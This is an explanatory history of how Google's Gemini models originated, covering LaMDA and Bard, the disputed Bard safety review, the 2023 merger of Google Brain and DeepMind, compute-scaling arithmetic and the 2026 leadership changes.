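# The Origins of Google's Gemini: The 2023 Merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

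## Google's two AI laboratories and its first answer to ChatGPT

Gemini is the family of AI models that Google began building in early 2023 and launched on 6 December of that year. Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, built it together, and Google merged them while the work was under way. Google started the project in response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By December 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from Gemini. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent staff a "Code Red" memo promising a model that would beat Gemini 3.

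### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google Brain started in 2011 as a collaboration between two Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. It worked on deep learning, which trains large, layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. In 2012 the team trained such a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats without being told what a cat was. Brain later wrote TensorFlow, neural-network software that Google released for free in 2015, and rebuilt Google Translate around a neural network. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that ChatGPT and most other language models use.

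Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind became known for programs that played games. Early ones learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's AlphaFold system later predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

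Brain belonged to Google's research division in California, under Dean, and did open-ended research in many areas. Much of that work went into Translate, Photos, Gmail and Android. DeepMind remained a separate subsidiary headed by Hassabis. It put large teams on a few hard problems and relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Its executives spent years seeking more autonomy from Google. When ChatGPT appeared, Google was therefore funding two leading laboratories under separate management, and the chatbot it had ready came from Brain.

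### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post in which two Google vice presidents opened the company's chatbot to the public, calls such a model a "prediction engine" (Hsiao and Collins, 2023). The model builds a response one word at a time, choosing from the words likely to come next. Always choosing the most likely word makes for dull writing, so engineers add some randomness.

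The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that the network multiplies and adds as it processes text. Training software sets these numbers by giving the model a stretch of text, comparing the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. No step in this process checks whether the text is true, so a trained model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

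All this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Google trained the largest version of its own chatbot model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). That version had 137 billion parameters, and its training took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's AI chips, which would have been about 160 years on a single chip.

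Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training that shapes how the model behaves. For LaMDA the hand-labelled data came to less than 0.001% of what the model had already read. Paid raters held 8,000 conversations with it to collect safety data, some of them natural, some on sensitive topics and some in which the rater deliberately tried to make it misbehave. Other raters marked whether each reply broke a list of safety rules. From those marks the model learned to predict the raters' verdict on a reply it had not yet sent. In use, LaMDA drafts several candidate replies, throws out those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a simple sum:

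3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Here P is the model's estimate that raters would apply the label. The reply with the highest score goes to the user.

In a further round of fine-tuning, aimed at factual accuracy, Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to look things up before answering, using a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one example, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had helped to inspire the painter Joan Miró, but Miró's career had run from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The model sent two queries, which returned nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

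The lookups helped, but an authoritative source could support only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world, a measure the researchers called groundedness. Making the model bigger improved its conversation and groundedness but, without fine-tuning, did little for its safety. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that the testers who deliberately tried to provoke faults mostly found common ones and missed rare ones. They called their work a recipe for eventually producing versions fit for release.

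### Why Google had kept LaMDA back

In November 2022, Google had a capable chatbot that few people outside the company could use. Those who could used it through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a handful of narrow demonstrations. People in the United States had been able to request access to the app since August.

Google had chosen to keep LaMDA from the public, over the objections of some of the people who built it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that the Brain team had wanted to release a limited version of Meena, LaMDA's 2020 forerunner, but executives refused because they thought it fell short of Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. Executives also turned down later requests to show LaMDA in public and to add it to Google Assistant. Two of LaMDA's lead researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in frustration. In June 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine,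 announced that LaMDA was sentient. Few scientists took this seriously, and Google fired him the next month, but according to the Journal, the uproar helped persuade executives against a public release they had been considering.

ChatGPT made the policy look like a competitive disadvantage. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees worried that Google was falling behind despite already having similar technology, 9to5Google (2022) reported, citing CNBC. Dean granted that a chatbot "really strikes a need that people seem to have", then turned immediately to the problems. According to Gizmodo, Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that a small start-up has little to lose from a model's mistakes, whereas Google would be risking its reputation. James Manyika, a senior vice president, also urged caution in public. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*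 (Curry, 2022) quotes him as saying that the technologies come with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

Google also had a financial reason for caution. Advertisers fund Google Search by paying for places on a page of links, and a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens that business whether its answers are good or bad. Google's executives talked about accuracy and reputation, and LaMDA's test results suggest that their worry about accuracy was sincere. But Google would have had reason to go slowly even with a much better model, so its caution is weak evidence of how highly it ranked safety. The next three months were a better test, because Google then had to weigh caution against pressure to move quickly.

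### The code red and the 100 days

The caution at the staff meeting did not last long. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups to deal with the threat and that management had declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) described the fear that users might come to ask a chatbot instead of using Search. According to a Times passage quoted in ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, Google reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products until a big conference expected in May. Trust and safety teams normally look for harm in a product. Moving them closer to the builders could have improved the products or left fewer people free to object, and the Times's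 description fits either.

In December, Pichai also brought in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings on AI strategy, although they had given up daily management years before. The New York Times reported the meetings in January, and ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* relayed the story.

Google put Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who later co-wrote the release post, in charge of producing a rival to ChatGPT. Her team had 100 days, according to a history of the project that WIRED published in March 2025, based on conversations with more than 50 current and former employees. Quartz reports that Hsiao told WIRED the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", and that she compared the work to "sprinting a marathon".

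On 31 January, before Google had announced its answer to ChatGPT, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) warned that the pressure to beat competitors could quickly override the industry's promises of responsible deployment.

### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) said that trusted testers would get it first and the public would follow "in the coming weeks". Bard would run on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a "much smaller model" that needed far less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. He promised that Google would use outside feedback and internal testing to make sure Bard's answers met a high bar for "quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information", and that the company would be bold and responsible.

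Pichai did not mention in the post that a much smaller LaMDA would probably get more facts wrong unless its lookups made up the difference. Thoppilan and colleagues had found that groundedness rises with model size. Pichai did say that Bard "draws on information from the web".

Google advertised Bard with its answer to a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. The answer wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European observatory in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, two days after Google announced Bard, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The mistake probably does not account for the whole loss. Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot version of its Bing search engine, built with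 OpenAI, the day before, and Google's own AI event in Paris on the 8th offered investors little in response.

The error was ordinary. Like the Gascoigne claim, it was a plausible sentence that a quick search would have corrected, and LaMDA's lookup step was meant to catch such errors. Either the lookup did not run or it failed to catch this one. The people who prepared the advertisement did not correct it either, which is harder to blame on the technology.

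Google's staff reacted badly to the episode. By early March, employees were questioning Pichai about Bard. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that the head of the product told them Bard was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". This lowered the standard that Bard had to meet, because people expect a search engine to be right and may be more forgiving of a brainstorming partner's mistakes.

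On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Around the same time Google employees began testing a larger version of Bard, nicknamed "Big Bard", according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. Google opened the smaller version on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release, to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list.

Google released Bard cautiously. A notice warned users that it might display "inaccurate or offensive information". Hsiao and Collins called it an early experiment and acknowledged that, in one of their own examples, it had given a common houseplant the wrong scientific name. Users could often choose from several drafts of an answer and check them with a "Google it" button. Google also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep it on topic. Fortune (2023) attributed this caution partly to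 the risk that a chatbot that gave bad answers could damage Google's image and advertising business, since billions of people reach the internet through its search engine.

Pichai warned that "things will go wrong", and on the first day Bard gave a mildly embarrassing answer. The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked it which side it took in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Its answer supported the government and expressed hope that the court would order Google to break up its monopoly, Fortune (2023) reported.

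### The dispute over the safety review

On 19 April 2023, Bloomberg reported that employees thought Google had rushed Bard out despite plain ethical problems. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) relayed the report the same day. One employee had called Bard a "pathological liar", and testers thought its advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving could get people killed. In February, someone wrote on an internal message board: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed with it, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

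The most serious allegation concerned Google's formal review, in which specialists assessed planned releases against the AI principles the company had published in 2018. Bloomberg reported that in March, shortly before Bard's release, these reviewers submitted a risk assessment saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled them. Gennai disputed this, telling Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, and that they had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

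Google responded that Bard was an experiment and that responsible AI remained "a top priority", according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*. But the article also quotes Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager, who said that AI ethics had "taken a back seat". InsideHook, unlike most retellings of Bloomberg's report, mentioned that other employees considered the safety checks adequate and thought Bard safer than competing chatbots.

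Two later accounts support Bloomberg's. WIRED's 2025 history described a shortened review in which managers overruled objections. It also quoted Hsiao, who defended Google's approach as "quality over speed, but fast", acknowledging the hurry but denying that quality came second. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* contains the most serious allegations. An unnamed former high-level employee said that the reviewers had called Bard unsafe and advised Google not to turn it on, and that Gennai edited their responses before passing the product to the leadership.

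Some of these claims are better supported than others. Many employees almost certainly objected, given a written message that thousands of people read. The claim that reviewers reported serious risks and the launch went ahead anyway is also well supported, and Gennai's own account is compatible with it. The claim about editing comes from one anonymous person and may describe the same event that Gennai called adding to the list. There are fewer witnesses than articles, because most of the coverage from April 2023 repeats Bloomberg, and the same former employees could have spoken to more than one outlet.

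People still dispute whether the conditions on the release were a reasonable response to the reviewers' findings. A waiting list limits how many people see a bad answer about scuba diving, and a disclaimer may lead some of them to check it, but the answer is just as dangerous to a diver who trusts it. On the other hand, ChatGPT and Bing were already in public use with similar faults, so holding Bard back would have protected people only from Bard. Any company that follows a competitor to market can make that argument, which is roughly the concern Axios had raised in January.

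On 20 April 2023, the day after Bloomberg's report, Google announced that it would merge Google Brain and DeepMind into a single unit.

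## How a joint model project became a merger

Gemini was already under way when Google announced the merger. Google Brain and DeepMind had agreed to build one large model together, and the press had known about the project for three weeks.

### From a memo to a merger

According to WIRED's 2025 history, James Manyika, the senior vice president who had publicly urged caution, told Sundar Pichai months before ChatGPT's release that Brain and DeepMind should work together. Each lab was using scarce computing power for its own goals. Google acted on the advice only after ChatGPT's release put it under pressure to move quickly.

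Jeff Dean made the same case in writing. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean recalled writing a one-page memo arguing that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain had a team working on language models, and other groups in Brain and Google Research were working on models that also handled images. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and an image-and-text model, Flamingo. Dean objected that this split up the best people as well as the chips, and proposed a single effort to train one model. In a later conversation, in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he remembered the memo as half a page long and said that Google should probably release it. Without the text, Dean's memory is the only source for its date and exact wording.

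After ChatGPT came out, WIRED reported, Dean, Manyika and Demis Hassabis took a plan to Alphabet's board for the two laboratories to build their most powerful language model yet. Hassabis wanted to call it Titan. The board was unenthusiastic, and Dean's suggestion, Gemini, won. A blog post by Google (2024) tells the story without Hassabis or the board: Titan was a placeholder that Dean disliked, and Dean proposed Gemini in a comment on a shared document. Both versions could be true. "Gemini" is Latin for "twins", which Dean thought suited two laboratories coming together. It was also the name of the NASA programme that prepared the way for the Apollo moon landings. (NASA launched its Gemini capsules on Titan rockets, so the losing name had something going for it too.)

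Oriol Vinyals, who led the technical work with Dean, said in the same group conversation that the project started in early 2023. The Information revealed it on 30 March, under a headline about Google and DeepMind pausing their grudges. According to The Decoder's *Gemini*, which summarised the report, work had begun in the preceding weeks, after Bard had failed to keep up with ChatGPT. The planned model would have a trillion parameters and be trained on tens of thousands of Google's AI chips, and Dean was personally writing code for it. Each laboratory had wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, but a person familiar with the situation said the computing power this would take left them with "little choice but to work together".

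The merger followed on 20 April. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". In the companion note, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Dean would now head big technical projects, the first of them a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", but they did not mention Gemini by name.

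A reader of that note alone could conclude that the merger produced the project. Google's 2024 post on the name gives the same impression by describing the merger first and then presenting the models as the new team's "first mission". This is probably a simplification, not an attempt to mislead. But the project began first, which matters for judging the merger because it shows that the laboratories could start sharing a project while they still had separate bosses.

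The accounts also differ on who deserves the credit. Dean told Latent Space that the memo was the origin of Gemini and that it "worked". WIRED credits Manyika with earlier advice. The notes to The Verge's July 2023 interview with Hassabis, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, present the merger as Pichai's decision, made under pressure from ChatGPT and Microsoft's renewed threat in search. These accounts are broadly compatible, since Manyika gave general advice, Dean proposed a specific project, and Pichai had the authority to reorganise the company. Dean describes the memo as a proposal for one model, though, and putting both laboratories under one chief executive was a further step.

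### How much difference one budget makes

Two large language models from spring 2022, both funded by Google, show what Dean was complaining about. DeepMind published Chinchilla on 29 March, and Google published PaLM, which Brain led, on 4 April.

A standard estimate of the compute needed to train such a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its guess, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and read 780 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times as many.

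The Chinchilla paper, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, also contained a rule for spending compute well. They trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that a developer with more compute should increase the parameters and the training text in equal proportion. In practice this means roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting that into the estimate gives

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

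so the best model size grows with the square root of the budget. By this rule, PaLM was badly proportioned. Brain could have spent the same compute on a model of about 145 billion parameters and given it nearly four times as much text. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, PaLM scored about 69% and Chinchilla about 68%, although PaLM led by more on some other tests. One of Google's laboratories had worked out how to train these models efficiently while the other was finishing a very expensive one the old way. This supports the part of Dean's complaint that concerned people and ideas.

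Suppose Google had a compute budget equal to Chinchilla's and PaLM's combined, and could either use it all on one model or divide it equally between two laboratories. This is not Google's real budget for 2023.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM, as trained | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
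| Best model for the whole budget | 161 billion | 3.2 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Best model for half the budget | 114 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The best model size and the amount of training text both scale with the square root of the computing budget, so halving the budget shrinks each by about 29%. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for how well a model predicts text, and by that formula the avoidable part of the error rises by only about 11%. If Google had only been choosing between one model and two slightly worse ones, the case for pooling would have been reasonable but not overwhelming.

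The goal of matching GPT-4 made the case much stronger. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, more than six times the budget in the illustration. Two laboratories each trying to match it would have needed about 13 times that budget between them. In an interview with Fortune, reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hassabis gave this as the reason for the merger. He said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning attempts to build a model as good as the best in the world.

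The shortage depended partly on how Google chose to use its chips, which also run its products and serve customers who rent computing power from it. Brain had also been dividing its own share among projects. One of the Latent Space hosts told Dean that a former OpenAI executive who later worked at Google had criticized Google for giving everyone a quota, whereas OpenAI would bet everything on one project. Dean somewhat agreed. Merging the laboratories would not have fixed that problem unless someone then moved chips from other projects to Gemini.

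### Who ran the new unit

Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit, Google DeepMind, responsible for developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Pichai called this an "elevated role". But on the day of the announcement, Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* that two people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams.

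Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind in its early days and started its deep learning team, took the senior research post under Hassabis. Zoubin Ghahramani, from Brain, joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins, who had co-written the post announcing public access to Bard, became vice president of product on Hassabis's leadership team. Kavukcuoglu also headed a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research, with members from across the merged organisations. Hassabis, Dean, Ghahramani, Kavukcuoglu and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg were to decide its membership within days.

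Manyika took over Google Research, which continued without Brain. It kept its work on responsible AI, quantum computing, the theory of algorithms, privacy, security, health and the climate. Some of Google's AI work, including responsible AI, therefore stayed outside the unit under Hassabis that was building Gemini.

On the organisation chart, this looks like a victory for DeepMind. Its chief executive ran the merged unit, its research head outranked Brain's, and the unit kept the DeepMind name. Dean still had a large say in Gemini as joint technical lead with Vinyals, who had worked under him at Brain before moving to DeepMind.

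The joint project did not strictly require a merger. Hassabis told staff that the unit needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". As head of a single laboratory, he could settle disputes over chips or people that might otherwise have had to go up to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu later gave a related reason in the group conversation with Dean. He said that how laboratories organised their teams had mattered less ten years earlier, when AI research was academic exploration, but that building a model like Gemini was a single large operation that needed many researchers to work on the same thing.

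### What DeepMind gave up

Before the merger, DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from Google. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had been negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. One idea was a structure like those non-profit groups use, on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so that spring.

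By 2023, DeepMind had no legal independence, but it had a good deal of independence in practice. People inside Google generally saw it as a place for ideas that might never find a use in Google's products. Alphabet had already started to treat it differently. In February 2023, more than two months before the merger, Alphabet said it would stop reporting DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact on the business. It would include DeepMind's costs in its corporate costs instead, because other parts of the company were using DeepMind's technology. This accounting change gave nobody new powers over the laboratory, but Alphabet's reason for it would have applied equally well to the merger.

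The merger gave Hassabis authority over far more people and chips, but the laboratory he had founded lost much of its independence. Whether DeepMind benefited overall depended on how much of the new unit's time and compute would go to Google's products.

### What the merger cost the researchers

The most obvious difficulty was the eight-hour time difference between London and California, which Dean said "is never a recipe for easy collaboration", although he thought the teams had coped well. Each laboratory had also built its own software for training models. The Information reported later in 2023 that they had compromised by using Brain's system, Pax, for the first round of training and DeepMind's, Core Model Strike, for later stages. This annoyed people who had to learn unfamiliar tools while under pressure to move quickly.

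Researchers also lost some of their freedom to publish. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told staff in February to hold back their papers until Google had turned the work into products. He gave that instruction two months before the merger, so competition with OpenAI explains it better than the reorganisation does. The rules had tightened further by April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that staff had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. This was a large change for both laboratories, and under those rules DeepMind might well have held back the Chinchilla result, at least for a while.

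Employees also told the Financial Times that work on Gemini increasingly came first when teams competed for data and computing power. This was predictable, since Dean's memo was meant to concentrate resources on one model. Researchers whose projects were unrelated to Gemini lost out, and they were doing the kind of open-ended work that had produced the Transformer and AlphaFold.

Google's leaders thought the merger was worth its drawbacks. In April 2024, Pichai told staff in Google's *Building for our AI future* that it had helped to speed up Gemini, and that combining the teams responsible for AI infrastructure had allowed "smarter compute allocation". The first Gemini models came out less than eight months after the merger, but the project had started before it, and nobody knows how long the two laboratories would have taken if they had cooperated without merging. Hassabis was still defending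 the merger in April 2026. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) summarizes him as describing it as joining Brain's compute to DeepMind's research culture. That description undersells Brain, which had a considerable research culture of its own.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

The arrangement that Pichai set up in April 2023 lasted a little over three years. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing daily control to Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, so the unit no longer had a chief executive of its own.

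The same day, it became public that Dean was leaving Google after 27 years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he was founding Discovery Loop with Vinyals and two other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. With Dean and Vinyals leaving, Gemini lost both of its original technical leads.

*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) described two competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, was close and that he wanted time to influence how it arrived. Pichai added that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role.

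Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) linked the leadership change to late models, departing researchers and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing coding. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the models needed to improve at coding.

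The same engineers thought that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google denied this and said the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Some details are hard to reconcile with that denial. According to Cai's (2026) Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Mountain View in 2025, and the day after the announcement he and Hassabis told staff that several non-technical teams would leave DeepMind for Google's corporate structure.

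Cai's sources also give some reason to doubt that Hassabis lost the job because Gemini was late. Two said Hassabis had handed Gemini's management to deputies shortly after starting it in 2023. Five said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. If they are right, Gemini fell behind while the man Pichai promoted was in charge of it, and the August announcement largely made an existing arrangement official. One engineer did tell Nolan that the company's troubles might have helped speed up the shift of power, and a chief executive is responsible for his deputies' work. But the sources are anonymous, and Hassabis could have wanted to think about larger questions even if he had already stopped running the model.

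The compute shortage had not ended either. Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left too few resources for coding. The merger had ended the competition for chips between Brain and DeepMind, but the combined lab was now in dispute over the supply with Google's cloud business, which rents them to customers. The cloud business's senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension.

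Pichai said Dean left because he wanted "to try something new". Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

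## What Google said Gemini would be able to do

Google first described Gemini in public on 10 May 2023, just under three weeks after announcing the merger. Pichai gave it only a few sentences in his keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Gemini was "still in training", and Google released PaLM 2 that day instead.

PaLM 2 was a text model in four sizes, which Google named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. In the published text of the keynote (Google, 2023), Pichai said that Gecko could run on a phone without an internet connection. Google had trained PaLM 2 on text in more than 100 languages and fine-tuned versions for computer security and medicine. Bard ran entirely on PaLM 2 from the day of the keynote, as did more than 25 new products and features.

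Pichai said that Google had created Gemini "from the ground up to be multimodal" and "highly efficient at tool and API integrations". It would also allow for later additions such as memory and planning. Google would offer it in several sizes after fine-tuning it and testing it for safety, but Pichai gave no figures for any of these goals.

### What the goals meant

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Software can prepare pictures in the same way by cutting them into small patches and turning each patch into numbers. The difficulty is getting the model to interpret them. DeepMind's Flamingo took an image model and a language model that were already trained, froze their parameters, and trained new layers to connect them. This takes relatively little compute, but training on pictures never changes the language model's parameters, and the language model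 cannot recover details that the image model has discarded.

A natively multimodal model trains on text, images and sound together from the start. When it wrongly predicts the words that follow a diagram, the correction changes the same parameters it uses for ordinary text. This could help with a photographed equation, for example, where the meaning depends on whether a small 2 sits above the line or on it. But the developer needs suitable mixed data before an expensive training run begins, and learning from one kind of data might leave the model less capacity for the others. Hassabis later told Albergotti, in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, that he had wanted Gemini to be multimodal because a universal assistant must understand its user's surroundings as well as language.

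A model can only produce tokens, so it uses a tool such as a calculator by writing a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of agreed formats one program uses to make requests of another. LaMDA could already use a few tools this way. Pichai did not define "efficient", but presumably he meant choosing the right tool with few wasted requests.

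Memory was a weakness because a model's parameters do not change while people use it. The model works from whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and anything else has to come from a separate store. Planning means choosing a series of steps in advance and revising them when one fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time but cannot recover from errors completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

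### The comparison with AlphaGo

Hassabis made a bolder claim in June, telling WIRED that Gemini would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. BGR's *Here's Why Google Thinks Its Gemini AI Will Surpass ChatGPT* repeated the remark and identified the two techniques behind AlphaGo as reinforcement learning and tree search.

Suppose a program picks between two opening moves, A and B, equally often. It plays 100 games against a copy of itself and wins 30 of the 50 that start with A, but 20 of the 50 that start with B. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program's parameters to make A more likely, and repeats this over many games. AlphaGo also had a network that estimated the chance of winning from any position.

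Tree search checks these instincts by looking ahead. Say the program rates its chances at 60% after A and 50% after B. If the opponent has a strong reply to A that would cut the chance to 20%, while the best reply to B leaves it at 45%, then B is the better move. Go has far too many continuations to check them all, so AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores whichever move has the highest value of

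average result + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here the prior is the probability the program gives the move before searching, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the priors are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the program has explored A 23 times with an average result of 0.55, and B twice with an average of 0.45, the formula gives 0.72 for A and 0.78 for B. The program therefore explores B next, even though B's average result is lower. As a move gets more visits, the second term shrinks and the average result matters more than the prior.

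In a language model, the "moves" would be pieces of an answer. Single tokens would be a poor choice because PaLM had a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, while a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. A better choice would be for the model to propose a few possible next steps in an argument and for a second model to judge which to pursue.

Judging is the hard part, because nothing comparable to the rules of Go determines whether a holiday plan or an essay is good. Hassabis acknowledged this difficulty in *Demis Hassabis*, an early 2024 interview with Patel, though he thought people could often specify goals for scientific problems. He also argued that better judgement reduces the need for search. By his rough figures, a traditional chess program looks at millions of possible moves per decision, AlphaGo at tens of thousands of positions and a human champion at a few hundred moves.

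Hassabis's claim also had a much weaker reading. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT, with people's ratings supplying the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If Hassabis meant only this, Gemini would have been like its main competitor in this respect.

### Leaks and delays

Most of the news about Gemini before its launch came from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. In June, it reported that Google's researchers were using YouTube to develop the model, according to one person with knowledge of the work. In August, it reported that the training used transcripts of YouTube videos and that lawyers had been brought in to keep out material that might infringe copyright.

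Google later confirmed the general practice. TechSpot's *OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos* quoted a spokesperson in 2024 as saying that Google trains its models on "some YouTube content", as its agreements with creators allow. The lawyers did not settle the copyright question. OECD's *Google Sued by Publishers for Using Copyrighted Works to Train Gemini AI* (2026) reports that major publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in New York in July 2026, alleging that it trained Gemini on millions of books and articles without permission.

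The August report also gave a launch target of autumn 2023, which hundreds of people were working towards. One person involved in the development said Gemini would handle text and create images from descriptions. Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI* (2023) reproduced a longer extract, in which employees discussed using Gemini to analyse charts and to control software with text or voice commands.

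By mid-September a small group of companies had early access to Gemini, three unnamed people told The Information. Bloomberg Law's *Google Nears Release of Gemini AI to Rival OpenAI* (2023) reported that these testers had a relatively large version, though not the largest. Its summary also said that the model seemed to make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 because it could draw on data from Google's consumer products, a claim outsiders could not check.

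Google then delayed Gemini's release. It had told some cloud customers to expect Gemini by November, Victor reported in *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*. Two unidentified people later put the release in the first quarter of 2024, according to Choy (2023) in *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI to 1Q 2024*. Google declined to comment to Choy on "rumors or speculation". The largest model was the main obstacle, according to The Decoder's *Google delays cloud rollout of its GPT-4 competitor Gemini*.

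On 2 December, The Information reported that Pichai had cancelled launch events planned for the following week in California, New York and Washington. One source said that Gemini did not reliably handle some non-English questions. According to 9to5Google's *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January*, the sources thought Gemini had matched GPT-4 only "in some respects". Two days later, The Information updated its story to report that Google would hold a virtual preview, perhaps that week.

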